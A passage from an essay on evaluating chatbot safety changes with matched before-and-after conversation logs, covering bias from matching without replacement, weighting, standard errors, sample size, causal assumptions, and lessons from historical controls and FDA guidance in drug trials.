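They judged balance by p-values, which is a weaker check than it seems. A p-value depends on sample size as well as on the size of the imbalance, and only the imbalance causes bias. Among chats that a worker chose to take over, customers in the treated group averaged 2.85 earlier chats and those in the control group averaged 2.40. The p-value was 0.12, so the difference counted as insignificant, but with several times as many pairs the same difference would have been significant.

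A more serious problem is that the researchers matched separately according to how each chat later turned out. One group was chats that the software had passed to a human because the customer was frustrated. Their matched controls began with similar messages, but those customers did not necessarily become frustrated too. Ratings in this group were 0.93 points lower than in the controls on a five-point scale. Some of that gap may exist because the group was limited to chats that had already gone badly.

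### When the old conversations run out

If each old conversation can be used only once and new conversations of some kind outnumber old ones, some of the new ones have to be matched to old conversations of a different kind. This can happen even if the old logs are much larger overall. The conversations affected are exactly those with scores above one half. Collecting more logs from both periods doesn't help, because the shortage grows at the same rate as the logs.

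In *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019), Sävje proved that the estimate is generally inconsistent when some scores exceed one half. This means that it does not converge on the effect on the treated, however large the sample. It is off by

P(e(X) ≥ p* | D = 1) × (E[Y(0) | D = 1, e(X) ≥ p*] − E[Y(0) | D = 0, e(X) ≥ p*]).

Here p* is the score above which the pool contains equal numbers of old and new conversations. It lies below one half because the surplus new conversations at high scores use up the spare old ones just below them. Below p*, the matching pairs each new conversation with an old one that has almost the same score. Above p*, it uses every old conversation. The bias is the share of new conversations that score above p*, multiplied by the difference in harm risk under the old system between the new and old conversations there.

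The formula requires unconfoundedness, more old conversations than new ones in total, and continuously varying scores, with the risk of harm changing smoothly with the score. The bias disappears if no score exceeds one half, or if the risk of harm is the same at every score above p*. Neither condition is safe to assume for chatbot logs, because a kind of conversation that has quickly become more common may also be unusually dangerous.

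An example with only two kinds of conversation does not meet the requirement of continuous scores, but we can find the answer by counting. Suppose an analyst has 200,000 old conversations and 100,000 new ones, and risky conversations have grown from 1% to 3% of traffic. In both periods, 2% of risky conversations and 0.1% of other conversations result in harm, so the safety change has had no effect.

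| | Old logs | New logs | Old conversations used as matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Other conversations | 198,000 | 97,000 | 98,000 |
| Harms in risky conversations | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Harms in other conversations | 198 | 97 | 98 |
| All harms | 238 | 157 | 138 |

The new logs contain 157 harms and their matched controls 138, so the change seems to have raised harm by 14%. This apparent increase is an error that arises because 1,000 risky conversations had to be matched with ordinary ones. Without matching, the old rate would have been 119 per 100,000 and the gap would have been 38 instead of 19, so matching removed half of the bias.

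The usual balance check, which flags standardised differences above 0.2, would miss the remaining imbalance. Risky conversations make up 3% of the new set and 2% of the matched old set, a standardised difference of only 0.06. Even before matching, the difference was only 0.14. A characteristic this rare can be badly unbalanced without producing a large standardised difference, so it is better to compare the shares of risky conversations directly or to require exact matches on risk.

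More data would make the result look more convincing. With the numbers in the table, the standard error of the difference is about 17, so a gap of 19 could easily be chance. With ten times as many logs, the gap would be 190 and the standard error about 54. The developer would then have strong statistical evidence that a change with no effect had made the chatbot more harmful. Sävje calls such confidence intervals "dangerously misleading". The bias can also make a change look better than it is. If the fastest-growing types of conversation were safer than average, perhaps because more people had started using the chatbot for programming, the matched controls would contain too much harm.

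Sävje still thinks it would be rash to dismiss matching without replacement altogether, and here the analyst can often solve the problem by putting fewer new conversations into the pool. This works because a score is below one half only where old conversations outnumber new ones of the same kind. If the analyst keeps a random half of the new logs, there are 1,500 new risky conversations and 2,000 old ones to match them with. Both sets then have an expected 78.5 harms. Because the half is random, it still represents all the conversations under the new system, so the analyst is still estimating the same effect.

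In general, the fraction of new logs that the analyst keeps must be smaller than the lowest ratio of old to new conversations of any kind. In the example that ratio is 2,000 to 3,000, so any fraction under two-thirds would work. Discarding logs makes the estimate less precise, and it can become too imprecise to be useful. If one kind of conversation had grown from 20 to 2,000, the analyst would have to discard more than 99% of the new logs. Adding older logs also lowers the scores, but more about the chatbot and its users may have been different when those conversations took place.

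### Other ways to deal with the shortage

Matching with replacement lets the analyst reuse old conversations, so one old conversation of a given kind is enough to match every new one of that kind. Guo and Rothenhäusler, in *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies* (2022), generally recommend it over matching without replacement unless there is good reason to think that no scores exceed one half. But the estimate may then depend heavily on a few old conversations, so the analyst should check how often each one is used.

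Weighting compares the old and new logs without pairing conversations. Each new conversation gets a weight of 1, and each old one gets a weight of e(x) / (1 − e(x)), the odds that a conversation with features x is new. In the example, an old risky conversation counts as 1.5 conversations and any other old conversation as 0.49, which gives the old logs the same mix of risky and other conversations as the new logs. Weighting uses all the old logs, but an old conversation with a score e(x) of 0.99 would count as 99 conversations, and a small error in estimating such a high score greatly changes the weight.

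The next table compares the methods when the safety change does work. The traffic is the same, but the change halves the rate of harm in risky conversations from 2% to 1%, which prevents 30 harms per 100,000 conversations. The table shows expected harms per 100,000 conversations, and the standard errors are for a fixed number of conversations of each kind.

| Method | Harms in new set | Harms in old set | Estimated effect | Standard error |
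|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 127 | 119 | +8 | 14 |
| Without replacement | 127 | 138 | −11 | 16 |
| Without replacement, with a caliper | 118 | 138 | −20 | 16 |
| Without replacement, half the new logs | 127 | 157 | −30 | 24 |
| With replacement | 127 | 157 | −30 | 18 |
| Weighting by the odds | 127 | 157 | −30 | 16 |

In the plain comparison, a successful safety change appears to have increased harm, and ordinary matching without replacement gives an estimate about a third the size of the true effect. The last three methods give the right answer on average. Weighting is the most precise of the three here, although that depends on having no extreme weights.

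A caliper removes the bad matches by leaving 1,000 risky conversations unmatched. The estimate of −20 is correct for the remaining 99,000 conversations, but they include too few risky ones to represent all 100,000. Pimentel and Yu (2024), in *Re-evaluating the impact of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease*, note that excluding treated subjects like this also reduces precision. Putting bounds on the missing part would not help much, because the old system could in principle have caused anywhere from 0 to 1,000 harms in the unmatched conversations, a range far wider than the effect. An analyst who uses a caliper should at least report how many new conversations dropped out and how risky they were.

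In a later comparison, Austin found that matching with replacement did no better than caliper matching without it. This is consistent with Guo and Rothenhäusler's advice, because both approaches avoid distant matches. The choice between them matters when the safety change would have affected the conversations that a caliper drops differently from the rest.

Capping the weights can bring the original problem back. Polak and colleagues cap each outside patient's weight at 1, partly because regulators might object if an outside patient counted for more than a trial patient. If the analyst did the same in the example, an old risky conversation would count once instead of 1.5 times, and the weighted old harm rate would be 138 per 100,000, the same as under matching without replacement.

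All of these methods still require overlap. Matching with replacement and weighting work with any score below 1, but matching without replacement requires scores below one half.

Even then, matching directly on many characteristics can leave too much bias. Jin (2026), in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, studied one-to-one matching that minimises the total squared distance between characteristics, assuming that every score is strictly below one half. With up to three continuous characteristics, the differences within pairs largely cancel out, and the remaining bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling error as the data grow. With four or more, this can fail, because in unfavourable cases the bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where d is the number of characteristics, while the sampling error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The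 bias then shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error when d is 4, and more slowly when d is larger. In Jin's simulations, 95% confidence intervals performed well with up to three characteristics but missed the true effect too often with four or more.

An analyst may have dozens of characteristics for each chatbot conversation, so matching on all of them directly is unattractive. The propensity score reduces them to one number, but Jin's guarantee does not cover errors in estimating that number. A sensible compromise seems to be matching exactly on risk category, matching on the score within each category, and then using regression to adjust for remaining differences. According to Guo and Rothenhäusler, regression after matching is more robust because it combines two ways of reducing bias.

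### Standard errors for pairs and repeated users

Abadie and Spiess (2022), in *Robust Post-Matching Inference*, show that an analyst can ignore the matching step when computing standard errors if the match is without replacement and the subsequent regression correctly describes how the outcome depends on the period and on every characteristic used for matching. The simple difference in harm rates leaves out those characteristics, so it will rarely meet the second condition. If the regression is wrong, the usual standard errors are not valid, even though the estimate of the effect can still be valid. Abadie and Spiess propose two easy alternatives, clustering the standard errors by pair or using a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs.

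Standard errors that ignore the matching can be too large or too small. In one simulation in *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026), which applies matching to data that follow the same units over time, the usual standard error averaged 0.257 when the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.086, an error that would hide a real effect. In another, it was 0.209 when it should have been 0.239, which would make false positives too common.

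For rare harms, however, the pairing itself makes little difference. Let b be the number of pairs with harm only in the new conversation, and c the number with harm only in the old one. The estimated effect is (b − c)/n, and its variance is approximately

[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n².

In the example with 157 and 138 harms, only about one pair would have harm in both conversations. The standard error is therefore about 17 harms per 100,000 whether or not the analyst accounts for the pairing.

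Significance tests that swap the labels "old" and "new" within pairs have another weakness. The pairs in a matched study depend on who was treated, so a different set of labels would often have produced different pairs, whereas in a randomised paired experiment the pairs are set before treatment. Pimentel and Yu give an example with four pairs and no treatment effect. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.06. Allowing for differences in score within the pairs raises it to 0.11, and using only the 3 of 16 relabellings that would have led to the same pairs raises it to 0.41. The problem is not limited to studies with few pairs.

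Repeated users are probably a bigger concern for chatbot logs. If one person has ten harmful conversations in a week, calculating the standard error as if they were independent counts them as ten pieces of evidence instead of one. Matching without replacement doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how often each conversation can appear. Clustering by pair doesn't either, because one person's conversations can be in many pairs. The Alibaba researchers clustered their standard errors by worker, which was appropriate in their study because the company had assigned workers to use the AI agent or not.

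*Robust inference for matching under rolling enrollment* (2022) deals with a similar problem in studies where the same person can serve as a control on several dates. Standard methods work if each control person appears in the match only once. If one person's records appear in different matched sets, those sets are not independent, and the analyst needs a method such as a block bootstrap, which keeps each person's records together. The simplest solution for a chatbot is to keep one eligible conversation per user in each period. The same user may still appear in both periods, so the analyst should resample users instead of conversations when estimating uncertainty.

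### How many messages are enough

When harm is rare, most of the logs contain no information about it. In an earlier invented example, the chatbot gave 5 bad answers per 100,000 messages before a safety change. If the number of risky messages stays the same and the share answered badly falls by 65%, the new rate is 1.75 per 100,000. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₀ and p₁ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of messages needed in each period is approximately

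n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)².

Detecting a fall from 5 to 1.75 bad answers per 100,000 messages takes about 500,000 independent messages per period. The analyst would expect only 25 bad answers in the old set and 9 in the new one. The formula is rough with counts this low, and an exact test may need somewhat more messages. Detecting a smaller fall, from 5 to 2.8, would take nearly 1.3 million messages per period, and a fall from 5 to 4 would take about 7 million.

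These figures are for independent messages, but messages from the same person are usually correlated. If each user contributes m messages and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the analyst needs roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many messages. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, the requirement almost doubles, to around a million per period.

If bad answers about self-harm occur only in response to risky messages, the grader needs to read only those. If 50 in every 100,000 messages are risky, 500,000 messages contain about 250 risky ones. Detecting a fall in the share answered badly from 10% to 3.5% takes about 230 risky messages per period, so the traffic needed is nearly the same. Grading only risky messages depends on a classifier that finds them equally well in both periods. The analyst should also keep to opening messages, as before, which means searching more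 conversations to find enough risky ones.

Matching each new message to several old ones also helps. With four old messages per new one, detecting the same fall from 5 to 1.75 would take about 223,000 new messages and 892,000 old ones. The developer could then evaluate the change in less than half the time after launch. But every new message needs four good matches instead of one. If the analyst still uses each old message once, old messages of every kind must outnumber new ones by at least four to one, and scores have to stay below one fifth.

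## What must be true for the comparison to be causal

The difference between two matched harm rates describes the logs, and an analyst has to accept five premises to interpret it as the effect of the safety change. In *Externally Controlled Trials*, Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026) state four of them formally for drug trials that take their control group from outside the trial, and treat the fifth, consistent measurement, as a requirement on the data. A randomised trial doesn't guarantee all five either.

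### The five premises

The premise that carries the most weight is unconfoundedness: given the measured characteristics, the two periods would have had equal harm rates without the change. For the effect on the treated, this means that

E[Y(0) | X = x, D = 1] = E[Y(0) | X = x, D = 0]

for every x that occurs in the new logs. Take people who open a conversation with the same words about not sleeping and have the same account history, some writing in September and some in October. The premise is that the old system would have responded harmfully to the same share of each group. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about how the new system would have handled September's conversations, so this is a little weaker than the version that Zhu and colleagues give, which covers both potential outcomes.

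Random assignment balances everything that affects harm, apart from chance differences, whereas matching balances only what the logs record. If more users in October than in September have just lost a job but don't mention it until the tenth message, their opening messages won't distinguish them from September's users. Zhu and colleagues call a difference in recorded characteristics "covariate shift", and a difference in outcomes that remains between comparable people "outcome drift". Matching corrects covariate shift but not outcome drift. An analyst can't measure the drift from the logs, because they contain no October conversations under the old system.

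Every kind of new conversation must also have an old counterpart, which is the overlap condition from the previous section. In a trial, the developer guarantees this by giving each user a known chance of getting either system. With logs, the analyst can check for counterparts, but only on the characteristics that the logs record.

Y(1) and Y(0) also need fixed meanings. Zhu and colleagues require a treatment that does not come in multiple versions, and chatbot releases rarely meet that standard. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, bundled a new model with several other changes. The bundle is still well defined, so an analyst can ask about the effect of the whole release, but not the effect of the new model alone. Randomising the bundle wouldn't isolate the model's effect either, because the developer would have to randomise the parts separately. The problem is harder when the system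 keeps changing during the study. If engineers edit the system prompt three times in October, Y(1) is an average over four systems and may not match the outcome under any one of them.

The old system is similarly ambiguous. So far, Y(0) has meant the outcome with the old system left unchanged, but a developer that had shelved the safety change would probably have kept making ordinary fixes. In a trial, the developer can apply those fixes to both groups, but in matched logs the estimated effect of the change includes the effect of any fix made with it or after it.

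The fourth premise is that one person's outcome does not depend on which system other people have. Randomising users does not guarantee this, as the earlier example of a teenager with a friend on the old system showed. Matched logs do better here because the change moves everyone to the new system, so the comparison is between two whole populations. If people stop sharing prompts that get around a filter because the prompts no longer work, that is a real benefit of the change, and a trial that randomised individual users would miss part of it.

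Comparing matched logs requires a different assumption, that neither period affects the other. A method of self-harm that the old system described in September can still circulate among users in October. People may also act before a change they know is coming. OpenAI announced its limits on information about past mass attacks weeks before the rollout. If some users hurried to ask before the limits took effect, the last logs under the old system would contain unusually determined people, and matching on topic would not remove them.

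Finally, the grader must make the same errors at the same rate in both periods. Suppose a change has no effect, so 50 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful both before and after it, and the grader catches 80% of them in each period. The grader also wrongly flags 20 harmless conversations per 100,000 in the old logs but only 10 in the new ones, because the new system ends more answers with a helpline number, which the grader treats as a sign of safety. The recorded harm rate then falls by a sixth, from 60 to 50 per 100,000. When harm is this rare, a shift of 0.01 percentage points in the false alarm rate distorts the result as much as a drop from 80% to 60% in the share of harmful conversations the grader catches.

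In a trial, one grader can label both groups over the same weeks, which removes labeling errors that depend on the date. Doing this wouldn't remove the error in this example, because the style of the new system's answers causes it.

### Why the date cannot be matched

In many matching studies, such as the one at Alibaba, some people receive the treatment and others don't on the same day. After a full rollout, the date alone determines which system a user meets. If T is the date of a conversation and t* is the date of the change, then

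P(D = 1 | X = x, T = t) = 1 if t ≥ t*, and 0 if t < t*.

Matching on the date would leave no overlap, so unconfoundedness has to hold without it. This means that among conversations with the same measured characteristics, the old system's harm rate must have been the same, on average, in both periods. An analyst who doubts unconfoundedness can usually collect more characteristics and match on those too, but matching can never use the date, which is the most worrying characteristic here.

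The analyst can match on parts of the date that recur, such as by comparing Sunday nights with other Sunday nights. School terms recur once a year, so October 2024 could serve as the control period for October 2025, but the chatbot and its users would then have had a year to change instead of a few weeks. One-off events, such as a celebrity's suicide or the launch of a rival chatbot, have no counterpart to match with.

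With close matches and large samples, the estimate therefore converges on

effect on the treated + E[μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) | D = 1].

Here μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the harm rates the old system would have had in the later and earlier periods, respectively, for conversations with characteristics x. The second term is the bias that remains in the before-and-after difference after matching on the measured characteristics. It includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as unrecorded changes in users, other product changes and changes in grading.

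The US Food and Drug Administration faces the same difficulty with medical records. Its 2023 draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials*, says that such differences between periods "are difficult to address using statistical analyses alone".

### Larger logs and the same bias

More data cannot solve this problem. A safety change might do nothing in a month when the old system's harm rate would have fallen anyway, from 100 to 90 per 100,000 matched conversations. The estimate would then centre on −10 per 100,000, although the true effect is zero.

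| Matched pairs | Typical 95% confidence interval, per 100,000 | Chance that the interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −37 to +17 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | −18.5 to −1.5 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | −12.7 to −7.3 | practically none |

A confidence interval reflects how much the estimate would vary across samples from the same two periods. That variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, but the drift does not depend on n. In this example, the drift exceeds the standard error above about 190,000 pairs.

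Zhu and colleagues represent the remaining bias as a single number, δ, and subtract it from the estimate, which shifts the confidence interval without changing its width. The analyst has to set δ from knowledge of the two periods. Discarding some of the new logs fixed the earlier shortage of old risky conversations, but it does not correct for drift.

Drift distorts the estimate less when the true effect is large. If the same 10% drift accompanies a change that cuts harm by 65%, the estimated cut is 68.5%. If the change cuts harm by only 10%, the estimated cut is 19%, almost twice the true figure.

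### Historical controls in medicine

*The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials* (Pocock, 1976) gives six conditions for accepting a historical control group. The table applies them to chatbot logs.

| Pocock's condition | Pre-change logs |
|---|---|
| The old patients received a precisely defined treatment, the same one as the new trial's controls | Met if the developer keeps a record of each model version, prompt and filter |
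| They come from a recent study with the same eligibility rules | Met, since the logs can run up to the change and one classifier can select both sets |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | Met if one grader labels both sets |
| Important characteristics have similar distributions | Matching achieves this for recorded characteristics |
| The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators | Met |
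| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | Doubtful, since other changes often arrive with the safety change |

Chatbot logs can satisfy most of these conditions better than ordinary medical records do, but the last one is the problem. Pocock also intended the conditions for trials that added historical controls to some randomised ones, so researchers could compare the two. A developer that has moved everyone to the new system has no randomised controls to compare with its historical logs.

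Pocock found large differences in death rates even under conditions that favour historical comparison. His 1977 letter to the *British Medical Journal* described 19 cases in which the same organisation had used the same treatment in two consecutive trials. The change in the death rate from one trial to the next ranged from a 46% fall to a 24% rise. Four of the 19 differences were significant at the 2% level, where chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one.

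*Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared 50 randomised trials with 56 historically controlled trials of the same six therapies. The therapy beat the control in 44 of the 56 historically controlled trials (79%) but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients had similar outcomes in both kinds of study, and the difference came mostly from the historical controls, who generally did worse than the randomised ones. Adjusting for prognostic factors, where that was possible, barely changed the results.

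Some of that gap may have other causes. Sacks and colleagues acknowledged that randomised trials could be too small to detect real benefits, but that doesn't explain why the historical controls did worse. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish disappointing historical comparisons. The work predates propensity scores, so the adjustments were probably cruder than an analyst could make now, but better adjustment would help only if the old records contained whatever made the historical controls different.

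Historical controls often make a medical treatment look too good, because care tends to improve over time and doctors may choose fitter patients for a new treatment. For chatbots, the bias could run in the other direction. If people now bring ChatGPT more serious complaints than they used to, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think possible, the old logs contain less harm than current conversations would without the safety change. A useful change would then look less effective than it is.

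Later comparisons gave mixed results. *A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups* (Diehl and Perry, 1986) paired 43 control groups from cancer trials with historical groups matched for disease, stage and length of follow-up. In 18 of the pairs, overall or relapse-free survival differed by more than ten percentage points. *Comparison of evidence of treatment effects in randomized and nonrandomized studies* (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2001) was more encouraging. Across 45 medical questions, randomised and non-randomised results correlated at 0.75 and differed by more than chance would explain in only seven cases, although the non-randomised studies tended to find larger effects. Many of the non-randomised studies had concurrent controls, so the result probably overstates how reliable historical controls are.

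The blinatumomab analysis described earlier also produced an estimate close to the later randomised trial's result. An externally controlled study can therefore give the right answer, but researchers may not be able to tell from its own data whether it has. Some studies also don't report basic precautions. Farah, Kenney and colleagues (2024), in *Examining external control arms in oncology*, found that 11 of 23 cancer studies reported no explicit method for making the external controls resemble the treated patients.

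### Controls from earlier in the same trial

Platform trials come closest to isolating the effect of time. Such a trial tests several treatments against one shared control group, and new treatments can join while it is running. For a treatment that joins in the second year, control patients from the first year are non-concurrent controls. Although these patients were randomly assigned to the control group in the same trial, including them can bias the estimate if outcomes change over time, as Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*.

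One remedy is to test whether the earlier and later control patients have similar outcomes, and to pool them only if the test finds no difference. Another is to fit a regression that includes time, since a control group recruited throughout the trial shows how outcomes are changing. Both methods need control patients from the later period. After a full rollout, no users remain on the old system, so the developer has no later control data to compare with the old logs and cannot estimate the trend after the change.

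Regulators are wary of non-concurrent controls even when the later comparison group exists. Bofill Roig and colleagues reviewed 37 guidelines from American and European regulators, most of them about external or historical controls more generally, and found concerns about comparability in 30. PharmTech (2026) reported that a revised FDA draft from June 2026 recommends concurrent controls for a platform trial's primary comparisons. Non-concurrent controls can make estimates more precise, but changes in standard care may leave some bias.

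### What drug regulators ask for

The FDA's 2023 draft guidance asks companies to settle the protocol, including the control group and the analysis, before an externally controlled trial begins. Apart from planned feasibility checks, they should make these decisions without seeing the external control data, and they should document every data source they considered. A chatbot developer may already know from routine monitoring how the old system's harm rate varied from week to week. It could make even an ineffective change look good by choosing the old system's worst month as the control period, so it should set that period by a rule that ignores the harm rates.

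The draft lists ten ways the two groups should be comparable, including time period, diagnosis, follow-up, outcomes and missing data. Diagnosis is a less obvious source of bias than the others. Doctors used to identify some genetic disorders only when symptoms appeared, but genetic tests now find them earlier. Patients in a historical control group would therefore die sooner after diagnosis than patients in a new trial, even if the drug did nothing.

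A classifier that selects conversations for a study can cause the same error. Suppose the old classifier finds 100 severe cases, of which the chatbot answers 20% badly. A more sensitive classifier finds those cases and 100 milder ones, of which the chatbot answers 5% badly. The harm rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, although no answer has improved. Running one fixed classifier on both sets of logs prevents this.

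The FDA also warns that an external control may be unsuitable when the expected effect is modest, because bias could explain it. Schneider (2024) reported in *FDA issues final guidance on rare disease drug development* that the agency's final guidance on rare diseases, issued in December 2023, typically limits external controls to effects that are "large and self evident" or to diseases with a well-understood course.

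The FDA's 2023 guidance on external controls is still a draft, with no final version among the 2026 entries in the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* through October 20. Another FDA draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), restates the agency's position. Externally controlled trials can support a drug when the disease has a well-defined course and the two groups are very similar, including in the other treatments they receive. The outcome must be objective and comparable between the groups, and observation must start at a comparable point in each. The effect must also be so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

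The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at an earlier stage. After a public consultation and a workshop in November 2025, it finalised a concept paper, according to its *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls*. It has not yet published the reflection paper, which will discuss when external controls are appropriate.

Approvals based on external controls are not especially unusual. Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, counted 45 between 2000 and 2019 in selected fields outside cancer. Several of the researchers worked for a drug company and favoured wider use of the design. Most of the approvals were for rare diseases with few or no good treatments. One drug, Kanuma, won approval after a study of nine infants with Wolman disease. Because almost every untreated patient dies, usually within the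 first year of life, a few survivors were strong evidence that the drug worked.

### The dispute over AMT-130

AMT-130 is a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a progressive inherited brain disorder. Its developer, uniQure, compared treated patients with propensity-matched people from Enroll-HD, an observational study of the disease. In 2024 the FDA agreed that such a comparison could be the primary basis for an application. In November 2025, according to BioSpace, uniQure said that the agency "no longer agrees", and the FDA later asked for a trial with sham surgery as the control. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* reports that by June 2026 the agency had changed its position again and accepted the three-year data as the basis for an application.

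The four-year results that uniQure (2026) announced in September show how much an estimate can depend on the control group. Twelve high-dose patients had declined 44% more slowly than their matched controls on the main clinical scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). Those controls came from an updated version of the Enroll-HD data. With the previous version, the slowing was 53.5% (p = 0.041). The high-dose group had 1,337 matched controls, so a shortage of old records did not cause the disagreement.

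uniQure argues that the updated controls make the drug look worse than it is. At four years, 53% of their data were missing, and the people who had left the study had been declining faster than those who stayed. This is a plausible explanation. But the company describes the analysis with the older data as post hoc, meaning that it did not plan the analysis in advance, and prespecification exists to limit exactly this kind of choice. The FDA has accepted the application for review and aims to decide by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

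### Where chatbots differ from medicine

Chatbot logs have some advantages over medical records. The two periods can be weeks apart instead of years, which leaves less time for drift. The developer stores both sets of conversations in much the same form, and one grader can relabel them all without knowing the dates. A doctor who wants to know how a patient's tumour looked five years ago has only the scans taken at the time.

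The analogy is weakest on the FDA's first condition, that the disease has a well-defined course without treatment. Huntington's disease progresses for biological reasons that change little from year to year. A chatbot's harm rate has no such natural course, because it depends on what people ask, which can change within days. The treatment is also less stable, since a developer may revise a chatbot several times in a month, whereas a drug usually keeps the same formula throughout a trial.

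Unlike most patients, who want their treatment to work, some people who ask a chatbot for dangerous information want the safeguard to fail, and they share whatever gets past it. The safeguard's effect may therefore be larger in the first month than in the sixth, even if the developer changes nothing else.

The FDA's preference for large effects does carry over, but how large an effect must be depends on how much the recorded harm rate can change for other reasons. Going by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's regrading, taking the user profiles away from their grader again would lower the high-risk share by 35% without changing any responses. If a developer could not rule out a grading change of that size, a reported fall of 20% or 30% would be weak evidence that the safety change had worked, while a fall of 65% would be harder to attribute to grading alone.

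## Changes in users and in the conversations that are kept

What people ask a chatbot can change a great deal in two years. Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that writing has fallen by that amount and practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, according to OpenAI data in Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

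Several kinds of drift could produce such shifts, and matching deals with some of them better than others:

| Kind of drift | Characteristics that can capture it | What matching still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Different people arrive | Country, language, account age, earlier use | Traits that the logs don't record, such as a recent bereavement |
| The same people change their habits | Each user's topics and frequency of use just before the window | New reasons for asking the same questions |
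| People disclose more | Very few, because the same words now come from different people | Distress that users hid in one period and mention in the other |
| Seasons and outside events | Weekday, hour, topic | One-off events that make a familiar topic more serious |

### New people and new habits

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed mostly because new users joined, rather than because individual users changed their behaviour. They followed about 12,000 users between April and September 2024, and separately sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from all new users. In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less. When the researchers grouped light users by the date of their first conversation, those who joined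 later already behaved differently from those who joined earlier.

By contrast, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found that in donated ChatGPT histories, conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose from a few percent to about a fifth of the total in roughly three years. Among 449 users, the expressive share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months later. It rose for 81% of these users. The share also rose in parallel among people who had started using ChatGPT at different times, which suggests that later arrivals did not cause the trend.

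The two results can both be right, because they concern different products and different behaviour, and one covers six months while the other covers three years. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's comparison also required at least 30 conversations spread over a year or more, so it leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT briefly and stopped. Spread evenly, their 13.7-point change is about 0.7 points a month. This matters little for windows a few weeks apart, but a control period from a year earlier would differ by about eight points. Change may not be that steady, however. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that users of Microsoft's workplace chatbot shifted from looking up information to refining content within 114 days.

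Account age is an obvious characteristic to match on, because newer users behave differently even when they ask for the same thing. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report on Claude that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Within the same narrow task, the gap was still about three points. Users may get better with experience, but the gap may also exist because less successful users left and Anthropic could not observe them.

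An analyst who matches users on account age cannot also match them on the date they joined. A user whose account is a week old in late October can be paired with one whose account was a week old in late September, but nobody who joined in October appears in September's logs. If October's newcomers differ from September's in ways that the logs don't record, the estimate will still include the effect of that difference.

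Newcomers probably differ from earlier users, because the large chatbots are still spreading to new groups. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups and a rising share of users with typically feminine names. OpenAI also reports that people over 35 in France and Czechia increased their share of messages by more than ten percentage points in a year. An analyst can match on age and country where the developer knows them, but matching on whatever led a cautious 50-year-old to start using a chatbot this year rather than last year is harder.

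### When people disclose more

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories that 300 people had obtained under European privacy law and donated. Participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations, and over time they did so more often and about more subjects. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Participants had to have at least 100 conversations, so these figures describe committed users. Part of the trend may be a response to the model, whose messages became more human-like over the same period.

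When users become more open about their distress, matching can create a bias that the plain comparison does not have. Suppose each period has 100,000 conversations, 10,000 of them with people in distress. Under either system, harm occurs in 1% of the distressed conversations and 0.1% of the others, or 190 conversations per period. The safety change has no effect, and the plain comparison correctly shows none. But the number of distressed people who mention their distress in the opening message rises from 2,000 in the earlier period to 5,000 in the later one.

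An analyst who matches on stated distress pairs the 5,000 new conversations that mention distress with old ones that also mention it, which have 50 harms per 5,000. The analyst pairs the other 95,000 new conversations with old ones that don't mention distress. Hidden distress is more common in these old conversations than in the new ones, so 95,000 of them have about 165 harms. The matched controls therefore have about 215 harms and the new logs have 190, so a change that had no effect appears to cut harm by about 12%.

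This assumes that the danger depends on the distress and not on whether the user mentions it. If the old system responded better to people who spoke openly, the numbers would differ. Either way, the opening message is not the same measure of distress in both periods. Using the same classifier for both periods doesn't solve the problem, because the relation between people's words and their condition has changed. Characteristics that don't depend on disclosure, such as the hour or the user's frequency of use, are safer but less informative.

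### Seasons and events

Recurring patterns are the easiest drift to handle. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. A ten-day window can contain two weekend days or four, depending on where it starts, so the windows should cover whole weeks. Requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m., a good reason to match on local time too.

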